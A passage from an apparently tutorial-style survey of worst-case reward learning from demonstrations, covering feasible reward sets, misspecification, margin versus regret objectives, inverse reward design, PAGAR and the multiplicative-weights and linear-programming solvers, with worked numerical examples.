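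A smaller ε makes more policies safe. In the household example with ε = 1, the weight on watering must lie between 1/2 and 2/3. Policy A then gains at least 1/2 and policy B at least 1/3, though each could lose 1 when only the signs were known. The guaranteed gain is still 5/7. If ε is below 5/7, no reward passes the test, so the signs and the assumption about the demonstrator can't both be right.

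W_ε also has a problem with scale. If all the weights are tiny, every policy earns almost the same, so the demonstrator is within ε of optimal whatever the weights' signs. For any positive ε, the set therefore contains a small ball of rewards around zero, pointing in every direction, so in a game over margins in the original environment the learner would again have to match the demonstrator. The designer can avoid this by fixing the scale before applying the test, as the household calculation does by making the weights sum to 1. Huang and colleagues also mention requiring the demonstrator to earn at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best return, assuming that return is positive, which treats small and large weights alike.

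### Why the set needs a bound

Demonstrations may give no information about some of the rewards a learner could face in a new environment. If W does not limit those rewards, all policies can have the same worst case. Lazzati and Metelli show this for regret, the return of the best policy for a given reward minus the return of the chosen policy.

In their example, a demonstrator has three actions in a single starting state, all of which keep it there, and it always takes the first. In the learner's environment, the third action leads to a second state, where the learner then stays. If the learner always takes the first action, the adversary can pick a reward that is k per step in the second state and zero in the first. This reward fits the demonstrations because the demonstrator could never reach the second state, so all its actions were equally good. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner's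 regret is 9k.

If the learner sometimes takes another action, the adversary can pick a reward of k for the first action and zero for every other action, which also fits the demonstrations. A learner that takes the first action half the time and the second action otherwise then has a regret of 5k. Since k can be arbitrarily large, every policy has infinite worst-case regret, so minimising it doesn't help choose between policies.

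The usual remedy is to keep every reward between −1 and 1. Huang and colleagues assume the same limits for their weights and treat this as being without loss of generality. Rescaling all the weights together does leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but once the demonstrations have fixed the scale of the weights on familiar features, the bound also limits how bad an unfamiliar feature can be.

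Their gridworld experiment shows how much can depend on that limit. A demonstrator crosses a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the learner must then cross a 50 × 50 grid that contains a fifth. Because the fifth terrain never occurs in the demonstration grid, no inequality from the demonstration restricts its weight, and the adversary can set it to −1. The learner avoided the fifth terrain completely and favoured the same familiar terrains as the demonstrator. The comparison policy, which used a random weight for the fifth terrain, did cross it. Huang and colleagues count the learner's avoidance as a success for safety, but the experiment doesn't measure how much return the learner loses by detouring when the new terrain is harmless.

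Suppose a detour replaces one step on unknown terrain with four steps on familiar terrain, and the demonstrations have fixed the reward for familiar terrain at −0.5 per step. Ignoring discounting, the detour's total reward is −2. If the designer assumes the unknown terrain can be no worse than −1, the worst-case policy crosses it, but if the designer allows −3, the policy takes the detour. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so the difference in route comes entirely from the designer's bound.

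The shape of the bound matters too. Lazzati and Metelli object that nobody knows what bias the limits of −1 and 1 introduce. In their example of a two-state environment with four deterministic policies, one policy is optimal for only a sixth of the rewards within the limits as the discount factor approaches 1, while an even split would give it a quarter. They propose bounding each state's value and each action's shortfall instead, which gives every deterministic policy an equal share in the demonstrator's environment.

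The unequal shares are mainly a problem for methods that average over rewards, which is what Lazzati and Metelli use their bounds to do. The most extreme rewards affect a worst-case learner however small their share of the set. Still, a designer may find it easier to judge how much harm a single bad action could do than how large the rewards could be.

### When the true reward is outside the set

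The worst-case guarantee covers the true reward only if the adversary could have picked it. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) point out in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that without this condition the learner may do worse than the demonstrator. They add that a narrow class of cost functions can lose information about what the demonstrator did, which partly explains why older methods sometimes imitate badly.

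Their alternative, generative adversarial imitation learning, replaces the hand-picked features with a neural network that can represent many more cost functions. The method trains the learner to visit states and choose actions much as the demonstrator does. But a designer who widens the set of cost functions to be sure it includes the true one pushes the learner back towards copying. If the adversary could use any cost function without penalty, the learner would have to match the demonstrator exactly.

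Syed and Schapire account for missing features in their guarantee with a representation error, ε_R, which is the largest gap in any state between the true reward and its best approximation using the available features. This error weakens the guarantee by 2ε_R/(1 − γ). An error of ε_R at every step adds up to ε_R/(1 − γ) over a run, and the factor of 2 appears because the errors in the learner's and the demonstrator's returns may be in opposite directions.

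With a discount factor of 0.9, the reduction is 20ε_R, so an error of 0.036 per step is enough to cancel the household robot's guaranteed gain of 5/7. The formula may overstate the damage, because one badly described state sets ε_R even if both policies rarely visit it. But the designer can't calculate ε_R without knowing the true reward, and more demonstrations don't reduce ε_R.

A wrong model of behaviour can exclude the true reward even when no feature is missing. Suppose a demonstrator can take a reward of 1 now or 1.1 at the next step, and discounts by 0.92 per step. Waiting is worth 1.012, so the demonstrator waits. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the later reward must be at least 1.11, and excludes the true value of 1.1. Under the learner's discount factor, waiting falls short of optimal by only 0.01, so an ε of 0.01 would bring the true reward back into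 the set. This is a good reason to allow some slack even for a demonstrator believed to be optimal.

The errors aren't always this small. Skalse and Abate study a learner that settles on one reward that fits the behaviour. They measure its error by a distance that is 0 if the inferred and true rewards rank all policies identically and can be at most 1. They prove that if either the assumed discount factor or the assumed transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the learner has no guarantee of a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large. Both results cover all three models in the table above. They show that nearly correct assumptions can't be relied on in general to give similar optimal policies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had suggested that they presumably would, but had proved only that the optimal policies might not be exactly the same.

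Both results come from large rewards that cancel out. Suppose the learner believes that an action leads to state x or state y with equal probability. A reward of +100 for reaching x and −100 for reaching y then averages to zero, so the learner can't distinguish it from no reward by observing the demonstrator. If the true probabilities are 51 and 49 percent, the average is +2, and this error can grow without limit as the rewards get larger. A wrong discount factor has a similar effect on potential shaping, because the added and subtracted rewards no longer cancel over a run.

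A worst-case learner considers a set of rewards instead of settling on one, but a wrong model can still harm it in two ways. The set may exclude the true reward, and it may include rewards like the +100 and −100 pair, which the adversary can then use. Limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 reduces the discrepancy in the example from 2 to 0.02. Skalse and Abate suggest that a restricted set might avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the designer would have to make sure it still contained the true reward.

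### Checks to run before solving the game

A designer can find some of these problems before computing any policy. The first to look for is a reward in conv(W) under which all policies tie, since this makes v* zero. A small linear program can determine whether some blend of the rewards in W equals zero. A constant reward also makes all policies tie, but it is easier to miss. If each feature marks one type of terrain and every state has exactly one type, equal weights give the same reward everywhere. No policy can have a higher discounted total of every feature than another, because the totals always add up to 1/(1 − γ). The designer can remove the constant reward by choosing one terrain as a baseline and describing the others relative to it.

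Rewards close to constant also make the demonstrations harder to interpret. Skalse and Abate prove that if the possible rewards include all those of a given size, very different rewards can lead to almost the same behaviour under either noisy model. For example, two nearly constant rewards with tiny but opposite preferences lead to almost the same behaviour, so a small error in estimating the demonstrator's policy could be enough to mistake one for the other.

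For each assumed sign, the designer can look for a plausible user who would want the opposite, such as the owner of desert plants, and recalculate the policy's margins with the sign reversed. If the loss is unacceptable and the sign is in doubt, the designer should include both the feature and its negated copy.

To test whether W is bounded, the designer can maximise and minimise each weight in turn, subject to the inequalities. W is bounded if every result is finite. It's then worth doubling the limits on features that never varied in the demonstrations and solving for the policy again. If the policy changes, the original limits should have a justification other than convenience.

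Missing features are the hardest to find, but a large v* can be a clue. It means that the demonstrator did poorly under every reward in the set, perhaps through carelessness or perhaps because they were pursuing something the features don't measure. The designer can compare recordings of the proposed policy with the demonstrations and ask the owner about any differences that no feature captures. In the household example, the owner might notice that policy A spills more water than the demonstrator did, while policy B spills the same amount. Once the designer adds a feature for keeping the floor dry, the adversary can put all the weight on it, so any use of policy A risks a loss. Using only policy B also risks a loss, because it waters less than the demonstrator. As a result, v* falls from 5/7 to zero, and the only safe policy is to copy the demonstrator.

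## Choosing what the policy is compared with

Two learners with the same reward set can choose different policies, because a policy's worst case depends on what the learner compares its return with. In the two-route problem from Huang and colleagues, the demonstrator takes the top route, which earns 100 under reward 1 and 70 under reward 2. The bottom route earns 90 under both. The reward set contains these two rewards and all blends of them. A learner that takes the bottom route with probability p earns 100 − 10p under reward 1 and 70 + 20p under reward 2.

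Suppose first that the learner maximises its worst-case margin over the demonstrator. The margins are −10p and 20p. The smaller is −10p, which is highest at p = 0, so the learner keeps to the top route and v* = 0.

If the learner instead maximises its worst-case return, only the smaller of the two returns counts. The smaller return is 70 + 20p for every p below 1, so the learner always takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90.

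A third learner minimises its worst-case regret. The best route earns 100 under reward 1 and 90 under reward 2, so the regrets are 10p and 20 − 20p. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 2/3, where both are 20/3, or about 6.7. In all three cases, a blend of the two rewards is no worse for the learner than the worse of the two.

| Policy | Return, reward 1 | Return, reward 2 | Worst return | Worst margin | Worst regret |
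|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top route | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Bottom route | 90 | 90 | 90 | −10 | 10 |
| Bottom with probability 2/3, otherwise top | 93.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | −6.7 | 6.7 |

All three learners are maximising a score of the same form:

```
score(π) = min over w in W of  [ w·mu(π) − b(w) ]
```

The baseline b(w) is zero for absolute return, the demonstrator's return for the margin, and the best possible return for regret. Subtracting a baseline shifts every return under a given reward by the same constant, and only the differences between these constants affect the choice. The demonstrator's returns are 100 under reward 1 and 70 under reward 2, so using the margin is equivalent to adding 30 to every return under reward 2. The best returns are 100 and 90, so using regret is equivalent to adding 10. If the amount added is c, between 0 and 30, the learner equalises 100 − 10p and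 70 + c + 20p, which gives p = 1 − c/30. Setting c to 0, 10 and 30 gives the three answers above.

The formula also shows when a learner has to choose a different policy from the demonstrator's. If W is closed and bounded, it must do so exactly when some policy earns more than the demonstrator under every reward that gives the demonstrator its lowest score. Switching to that policy with a small probability then raises the lowest scores without pushing any other score below them.

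When the score is the margin, the demonstrator scores zero under every reward, so another policy is chosen only if it beats the demonstrator under every reward in W. When the score is absolute return or regret, the demonstrator scores lowest only under reward 2, where the bottom route is better. The learner then moves away from the demonstrator's policy, but gets a lower return than the demonstrator if reward 1 is true. The margin learner avoids that loss but has no protection against the demonstrator's mistakes. If reward 2 is true, it misses the extra 20 from the bottom route.

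### Absolute return, with or without a demonstrator

Maximising the worst-case return doesn't require a demonstrator. The designer can specify W entirely through known inequalities, as Syed and Schapire did in a driving run without a demonstration. Demonstrations matter only because they narrow W.

This is convenient in a new environment, where we may not know how well the demonstrator would have done. Huang and colleagues require only that the two environments have the same features. They can also combine demonstrations from different environments by keeping only the rewards under which each demonstrator was close to optimal.

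Huang and colleagues test this on cartpole, a standard control task in which a cart moves from side to side to balance a pole. They add a blue block to the left of the centre and a yellow block to the right, and don't tell the learner the reward for passing either. Demonstrator A worked with only the blue block present, and demonstrator B with only the yellow one. Both tended to move to the right. A learner that saw only A's demonstrations stayed in a narrow range slightly right of the centre and avoided both blocks. With B's demonstrations as well, the learner ranged further to the right, past the yellow block. The results cover where the cart spent its time, so they show how adding a second demonstrator makes the learner less cautious, but not how much return this gains.

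The main objection to absolute return is that it concentrates on rewards under which every policy does badly. Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023), in *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, make this point about choosing medical or social treatments using data from a trial whose participants may not represent the wider population. They compare the same three objectives, but the unknown is the population rather than the reward.

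Different numbers for the two routes show how much reward this can lose. Suppose the top route earns 100 under reward 1 and 10 under reward 2, while the bottom route earns 11 under both. The learner with the absolute objective takes the bottom route. Compared with the top route, it earns 1 more if reward 2 is true and 89 less if reward 1 is true, even though the demonstrator on the top route is never more than 1 short of optimal. A learner that minimises worst-case regret would take the bottom route with probability only 1/90, and its worst-case regret would be just under 1.

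### Why absolute return needs a reference point

The choice can also depend on a constant added to a reward, even though the constant doesn't change how policies rank under that reward. In the original two-route problem, suppose reward 2 gives an extra 3 at every step whatever the learner does. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a run that never ends, this adds 30 to both routes. The top route now earns 100 under either reward, and the bottom route earns 90 under reward 1 and 120 under reward 2. The learner with the absolute objective switches to the top route, although the bottom route is still better by 20 under reward 2.

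Demonstrations can't reveal this constant. In a margin or a regret it cancels, so neither of those learners changes its choice.

The zero reward causes a related problem. If W contains it, no policy can guarantee a return above zero. Both routes then have a worst case of 0, and so does staying at home if that earns nothing under any reward. The learner therefore has no reason to choose a route that earns at least 70 under both original rewards over staying at home.

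Unless the designer fixes the scale of the weights, the set that Huang and colleagues derive from a nearly optimal demonstrator contains the zero reward. When ε is positive, it also contains small rewards pointing in every direction, so any policy with nonzero feature totals has a negative return under at least one of them. Staying at home then has a strictly better worst-case return than any such policy. Their two-route example avoids this because it allows only the two rewards and their blends. Including the zero reward doesn't affect a learner that minimises regret, because every policy has zero regret under it.

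### Inverse Reward Design and the lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, met the same problem when learning from a written reward function instead of demonstrations. A designer writes a proxy reward with a particular training environment in mind, and the robot treats it as evidence about the true reward. In their model, a designer is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in training earns a high true return:

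```
P(proxy given w)  ∝  exp( β · w·mu_train )
```

Here mu_train is the feature expectations of a robot that follows the proxy in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot combines this likelihood with a prior distribution over w to obtain a posterior, the probability of each w given the proxy. If the training environment has no lava, behaviour there gives no information about the weight on lava, so that weight stays uncertain whatever the proxy assigns to it. The robot draws a sample of weights from the posterior, uses it as W, and plans for the worst weights in it.

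Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the worst-case plan depends on where the zero point of the features is set. Suppose a robot must choose between two actions, and the designer subtracts the second action's features from both, leaving the second with only zeros. The robot will now choose the second action unless every sampled weight favours the first. The subtraction would not change the choice of a robot that maximised its expected reward. The researchers conclude that "rewards are not absolute, they are relative" and try three reference points.

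One reference point is the initial state, with its features set to zero. A very uncertain robot then tends to stay where it is. Another is mu_train, the feature totals from training. With this reference, the robot maximises its guaranteed margin over an imagined demonstrator that followed the proxy reward in the training environment. If the demonstrator's feature totals are out of reach in the new environment, the guaranteed margin can be negative.

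The remaining reference differs for each weight vector and is the logarithm of the sum (or integral) of exp(return) over all possible trajectories. The largest return dominates this sum, so the reference is usually close to the best achievable return and the objective is close to regret. In the two-route problem, the reference would be 100.0 under reward 1 and 90.0 under reward 2, which match the best returns to one decimal place.

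In a preliminary comparison, the training totals worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to their training and test maps being similar, and expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

Worst-case methods also differ in how often the adversary may change the reward. Suppose one route earns 10 then 0 under the first reward and 0 then 10 under the second, while another route earns 3 at both steps under either. If the adversary must pick one reward for the whole run, the first route guarantees 10 and the second 6. If it may pick a new reward at every step, the first route guarantees 0 and the second still guarantees 6. Huang and colleagues suspect that allowing a new reward at every step is too pessimistic, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it much more reliable in their experiments. They suggest this is because a finite sample of weight vectors may not include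 one that is bad for every type of terrain at once.

The main experiment in "Inverse Reward Design" used Lavaland, a grid on which a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. The experiment compared a robot that followed the proxy reward literally with one that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning, and measured how often each entered lava.

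In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava that was never active in training. In another, it had two sensors whose readings agreed on every training terrain, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one in both versions. With two sensors, it headed for targets on which both readings agreed.

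A harder version described each square with 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and had no lava feature. When the designer fitted the proxy directly to those numbers, using examples of dirt, grass and target, the results were similar to those of the simple versions. When the proxy depended on a classifier trained only on those three terrains, every method did worse, because the classifier could easily misclassify at least one lava square as a target.

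The measure in this experiment counts only entries into lava, so a robot that took unnecessary detours would score just as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as "a giant pot of gold". They expect the robot will need to ask the designer about such cases. The robot could not learn from a different reference point whether the unfamiliar thing is good.

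### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret in 1951, and Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to decision processes with uncertain rewards. In the notation used here, their definition is

```
regret(π, w) = (max over π′ of w·mu(π′)) − w·mu(π)
δ = min over π of  [ max over w in W of  regret(π, w) ]
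```

W may come from limits a user supplies, from the user's answers to questions, or from observed behaviour. If the true reward is in W, no policy can do better than the minimax-regret policy by more than δ. This includes the demonstrator's policy, so in the two-route problem the learner can't fall more than 6.7 below the demonstrator.

If W contains only rewards under which the demonstrator is within ε of optimal, the demonstrator's worst regret is at most ε, so δ is at most ε too. In the same environment, a learner that minimises worst-case regret can therefore lose at most ε under any reward in W by departing from the demonstrator's policy. If the demonstrator is optimal under every reward in W, copying it gives a worst regret of zero, and this learner has no more reason to depart from it than the margin learner does.

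The adversary in this game has to randomise to cause any regret. If it announced one reward, even a blended one, the learner would plan for that reward and have no regret. Suppose instead that it draws reward 1 with probability 2/3 and reward 2 otherwise. Both routes then earn 90 on average, so a planner that assigned these probabilities to the two rewards would be indifferent between the routes. Someone who knew the reward in advance would earn 96.7 on average, so the expected regret is 20/3 whatever the learner does.

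Regan and Boutilier explain that planning one step at a time doesn't seem to work for regret, because it would let the adversary set the reward separately at each stage. The adversary's task is also harder than in the other two games, because for a fixed policy, return and margin are linear in w, whereas regret is the maximum of many linear functions. Maximizing it may require checking many corners of W. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) cites a result that computing the minimax-regret policy is intractable in general.

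Minimax regret also depends on which alternatives exist, including ones the learner never uses. If a third route earns nothing under reward 1 and 100 under reward 2, and both rewards stay in the set, the regrets under reward 2 rise to 30 for the top route and 10 for the bottom route. The minimax-regret learner never takes the third route, but its probability of taking the bottom route rises from 2/3 to 1, with a worst-case regret of 10. The other two learners don't change their choices.

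The relative scale of the rewards still matters. Doubling reward 2 doubles the regrets under it, and in the original problem this raises the probability of the bottom route to 4/5. Measuring regret removes arbitrary constants, but one must still decide how large each candidate reward should be compared with the others.

A low regret also doesn't ensure an acceptable return. If every policy does badly under some reward, the policy with the lowest regret can too. The limit on regret applies only to the average over the learner's random choices, so a single run can exceed it. In the two-route problem, the learner takes the top route in one run out of three, and its regret in that run is 20 if reward 2 is true. The bottom route is better for someone who needs a return of at least 90 every time.

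Lei and colleagues suggest the margin when the existing policy is reasonably good and the aim is a safe improvement. They recommend regret when there is no strong baseline, and accept absolute return when a decision-maker specifically wants protection against the worst outcomes. For a learner with demonstrations, the demonstrator's quality therefore affects which rewards are plausible and also determines whether the demonstrator's return is worth protecting.

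### Measuring what the evidence leaves undecided

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) places these objectives in a more general framework. A problem consists of feedback, which determines a set of feasible rewards, and an application, which has a loss function. The learner chooses the output with the smallest worst-case loss. Lazzati and Metelli call that loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application.

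For planning, the loss is regret, so the uninformativeness in the two-route problem is 20/3. For imitation, the loss is the absolute difference between the learner's return and the demonstrator's. Copying the top route makes this difference zero, so the same evidence is enough for imitation but not for planning.

This gives more information than testing whether all the feasible rewards have the same optimal policy. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, the first of three actions earns 1 under one reward and 1 − Δ under another. The second action earns 0 under the first reward and 1 under the second, and the third earns nothing under either. The two rewards have different optimal actions, but if Δ is 0.1, always taking the first action has a regret of at most 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli suggest mixing the first two actions equally, which would be a mistake by their own criterion because its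 regret is 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture takes the second action with probability 1/11 and has a worst-case regret of about 0.09.

They provide an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that estimates how much better one given policy is than another, which is a narrower task than choosing a policy. The feasible rewards determine the lowest and highest possible difference in return, and the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is halfway between them. In the two-route problem, the bottom route's advantage over the top route lies between −10 and 20, so the estimate is 5 and the error is at most 15.

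Lazzati and Metelli demonstrate Rob-ReL on a simulated three-lane road scattered with balls, squares and triangles. A hypothetical person, Alice, values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm estimates how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left, using one set of demonstrations, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. The true difference is 0.39. Rob-ReL calculates that the feasible differences run from −0.62 to 1.02 and returns 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error of 1.64.

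The range includes zero, so this feedback doesn't even determine which policy Alice prefers. Rob-ReL outputs its worst-case error along with its estimate, so the user can see this. The simulation used the exact policies and transition probabilities, so the only uncertainty was about the reward.

### Protagonist and antagonist policies

Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, apply minimax regret to imitation with neural networks. The name stands for Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward. The protagonist is the policy that the learner will eventually use. The antagonist is a second policy, trained to do as well as possible under the current reward, and it stands in for the unknown best policy. The algorithm repeats three steps:

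1. Train the antagonist on the current reward.
2. Train the protagonist on the same reward, partly using the antagonist's trajectories.
3. Change the reward to increase the antagonist's lead over the protagonist, with a penalty if the reward no longer fits the demonstrations well enough.

The fit must be at least a threshold δ (different from the δ that measured worst-case regret above). In the simplest version, the fit is the demonstrator's return minus the best possible return, so this requirement is the same as assuming that the demonstrator is within −δ of optimal. The reward set is then like the one Huang and colleagues use.

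Zhou and Li are mainly concerned with whether the learner completes a task. They call a reward aligned if its highest returns form a success band, where every policy completes the task, and some lower returns form a failure band, where every policy fails. Their theorem says that the minimax-regret policy stays out of the failure band of every aligned reward in the set if two conditions hold:

- The set contains at least one aligned reward, and the narrowest gap between success and failure bands is wider than any of the bands.
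- Some policy is in the success band of every aligned reward, and its regret under every misaligned reward is smaller than that narrowest gap.

The proof starts from the policy in the second condition. Its worst regret is smaller than the gap, so the minimax-regret policy's must be too. Under an aligned reward, a policy in the failure band would have a regret at least as large as the gap, so the minimax-regret policy can't be in that band.

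To guarantee success, Zhou and Li keep the first condition and require the policy's regret to be smaller than the narrowest success band under every reward in the set. If success in the two-route problem means an average return within 8 of the best, the minimax-regret mixture succeeds under either reward because its worst regret is 6.7. The top route fails under reward 2, and the bottom route fails under reward 1.

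They also construct a small task in which the learner must visit each of two states at least half the time. To succeed, it has to take a certain action with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.70. The policy for the reward that best fits the demonstrations fails because it always takes this action. The minimax-regret policy succeeds if the reward set also includes rewards that fit less well, with δ below 1.1 (the best fit scores about 2.8). Enlarging the reward set therefore helps the learner complete this task, although it cannot reduce the worst regret.

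A designer can't check these conditions without knowing which rewards are aligned and how wide their bands are. A later version, *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024), replaces success and failure with a ranking of policies, some of which are acceptable. Zhou and Li argue that the conditions are easier to meet when a task has a clear outcome, such as reaching a target. They also think it reasonable to expect the demonstrator to have low regret across the set. In practice, they recommend starting with a small set and adjusting it according to how well the learner does.

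They tested the method in small mazes where the learner sees only a few squares ahead. With ten demonstrations or only one, the combined method reached high returns with less experience than the imitation methods they built it on. They also took ten demonstrations from one maze and trained the learner in others with more walls or a different layout, where the combined method again did better than the alternatives. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the 2023 version needed half as many training iterations as its competitors to reach the same performance.

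Another test used only recorded data, with expert demonstrations and a second set of recordings from random behaviour. Zhou and Li added their method to RECOIL, an existing imitation method, and averaged the scores over four runs:

| Simulated robot | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.87 ± 2.69 | 111.16 ± 0.51 |
| HalfCheetah | 80.84 ± 17.62 | 92.94 ± 0.10 |
| Walker2d | 108.40 ± 0.04 | 108.40 ± 0.12 |
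| Ant | 113.34 ± 2.78 | 121 ± 5.86 |

The average improved for three robots and stayed the same for Walker2d. With only four runs, the ranges for HalfCheetah and Ant overlap, so the clearest evidence of a gain is Hopper's improvement of about 4 percent.

These scores measure return under each simulator's own reward. They suggest that training against many plausible rewards can help a learner imitate, but they don't test the limit on regret. That limit also assumes that the antagonist is the best policy for the current reward. A neural network trained for a limited time may fall short, in which case the algorithm underestimates the protagonist's regret.

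## Computing the worst-case policy

The household and two-route examples have only two or three policies, so setting two margins equal is enough to find the best mixture. Real tasks have far more policies. With 4 actions in each of 100 states, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, about 10⁶⁰, which is too many for any computer to list their margins. Syed and Schapire's algorithm avoids this listing. It only needs to find the best policy for given weights and calculate that policy's feature expectations, both of which are standard operations in reinforcement learning.

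### Multiplicative weights

The algorithm plays the game for T rounds. It starts with equal weights on the k features, and each round has three steps:

1. Find the best policy for the current weights.
2. Calculate its feature expectations and subtract the demonstrator's, which gives a margin for each feature.
3. Multiply each feature's weight by β^margin, where β is between 0 and 1, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.

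The update shrinks the weights of features with positive margins and increases the weights of those with negative margins, so weight shifts to the features on which the learner does worst relative to the demonstrator. After T rounds, the algorithm returns a mixed policy that follows each round's policy with probability 1/T. Syed and Schapire also rescale the margins to lie between 0 and 1, and they set β to 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), so that the weights change less per round when T is larger.

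Two rounds with the household robot show how this works. The demonstrator's feature expectations for watering and papers are (4, 3), policy A's are (6, 2), and policy B's are (3, 6). We use β = 0.8 on the raw margins to make the steps large.

In round 1 the weights are (0.5, 0.5). A earns 4 and B earns 4.5, so the learner picks B, with margins of −1 on watering and +3 on papers. The weight on watering becomes 0.5 × 0.8⁻¹ = 0.625 and the weight on papers becomes 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.71 and 0.29.

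In round 2, A earns 4.84 and B earns 3.87, so the learner picks A, whose margins are +2 and −1. The weights become 0.71 × 0.8² = 0.45 and 0.29 × 0.8⁻¹ = 0.36, which rescale to 0.56 and 0.44.

An equal mixture of these two policies has margins of 0.5 and 1, so it guarantees a gain of 0.5. The next five rounds pick B, A, A, B and A. After seven rounds the learner has picked A four times and B three times, which matches the worst-case mixture and guarantees a gain of v* = 5/7. The match is exact only because of the numbers in this example. No single round produces this mixture, because each round picks either A or B.

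The mixture works because its margin under any fixed weights is at worst slightly below v*. In each round the learner plays the best reply to known weights, and no choice of weights can bring a best reply's margin below v*, so the learner's average payoff is at least v*. The weight updates have no regret, meaning that over many rounds they serve the adversary almost as well as the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. Under any fixed weights, the mixture's margin can therefore be only slightly below the learner's average payoff. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) applies the same argument to a fairness problem and allows the learner's replies to be only approximately best, in which case the planner's error adds to the adversary's average regret.

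### How many rounds and demonstrations

Syed and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's return is at least the demonstrator's return plus v* − ε if

```
T ≥ 9 ln k / ( 2 (ε′(1 − γ))² )         rounds
m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / ( ε′(1 − γ) )²         demonstrations
ε = 3ε′ + (planning, measurement, truncation and representation errors)
```

For ten features, γ = 0.9, ε′ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 1,040 rounds and 1,200 demonstrations. Even if all the other errors are zero, ε is 3. The features lie between −1 and 1 and the weights sum to 1, so returns lie between −10 and 10. An error of 3 is 15 percent of that range. If v* is below 3, the learner could do worse than the demonstrator. Cutting the error to 0.3 takes 100 times as many rounds and demonstrations.

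Truncation error arises because recordings end while the discounted sum goes on forever. Recordings of 47 steps would add 0.2 to ε here.

The number of features matters much less than the accuracy. Going from 10 features to 1,000 triples the bound on the number of rounds, whereas the bound for Abbeel and Ng's feature matching grows 300-fold. An actual run may need far fewer rounds than the bound.

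Under the true weights, at least one of the T policies does as well as the mixture. Syed and Schapire mention this for designers who want a single policy, but designers can't tell from this which one to use. In the household example, that policy is A if watering matters most and B if papers do.

They also sketch a version for a learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities. The learner estimates these from the demonstrations and assumes that any action the demonstrator rarely took leads to a "dead state". This makes the learner cautious about the environment as well as the reward, and probably keeps its plans close to what the demonstrator did. Their bound on the number of demonstrations then grows with at least the cube of the number of states.

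### Solving the game in one step

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replace the rounds with a single linear program. Its main variables are x(s,a), the expected discounted number of times the learner takes action a in state s:

```
maximise  B
such that Σ x(s,a)·φᵢ(s,a) − mu_E(i) ≥ B                     for every feature i
          Σₐ x(s,a) = start(s) + γ Σ x(s′,a′)·P(s given s′,a′)   for every state s
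          x(s,a) ≥ 0
```

The first line of constraints makes B a lower bound on every feature's margin, so the largest possible B is v*. The second line requires the learner to act in each state as often as it starts or arrives there. Every x that satisfies these constraints corresponds to a policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

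The designer can turn any mixed policy into an ordinary one that randomises at each step and has the same expected return, by averaging the visit counts and then doing the same division. Suppose one policy visits a junction 9 times and always turns left, while another visits it once and turns right. An equal mixture of the two becomes a policy that turns left there with probability 0.9, because the first policy makes 9 of the 10 visits.

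Syed and colleagues timed both methods on square grids, each divided into regions with one feature per region. The table gives the average time over ten trials to find a policy that earns at least 95 percent of the demonstrator's return.

| Grid | Features | Multiplicative weights | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 5.8 s | 1.5 s |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 1,402 s | 11 s |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,470 s | 589 s |

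The multiplicative-weights times are for the faster of two standard planners. The linear program is over 100 times faster with many features, but only 2.5 times faster on the largest grid, where it has to solve for 262,144 visit counts. The demonstrators were optimal, so this test measures speed, not improvement over the demonstrator. In the driving test described earlier, where the demonstrator was suboptimal, multiplicative weights did better because it chose better among tied policies.

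### Reward sets with too many corners

Multiplicative weights keeps one number for each corner of the reward set. Syed and Schapire's set has one corner per feature, but a set that comes from inequalities or from a nearly optimal demonstrator can have far more. With 25 features, the box of weights between −1 and 1 has over 33 million corners. Huang and colleagues therefore use methods that don't list the corners.

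Huang and colleagues' exact method uses the ellipsoid algorithm, which maintains an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that is certain to contain the solution. The algorithm tests the ellipsoid's centre. If the centre fails, a separation oracle supplies an inequality that the solution satisfies but the centre violates, and the algorithm draws a smaller ellipsoid around the part of the old one that satisfies it. The method needs one oracle for rewards, described earlier, and another to decide whether any policy can achieve a given list of feature expectations. They build the second from an ordinary planner. A list is unachievable exactly when, for some weights, it would earn more than the best policy for those weights. If the search finds no such weights, a mixture of the policies that the planner returned during the search achieves the list, and this mixture is the worst-case policy.

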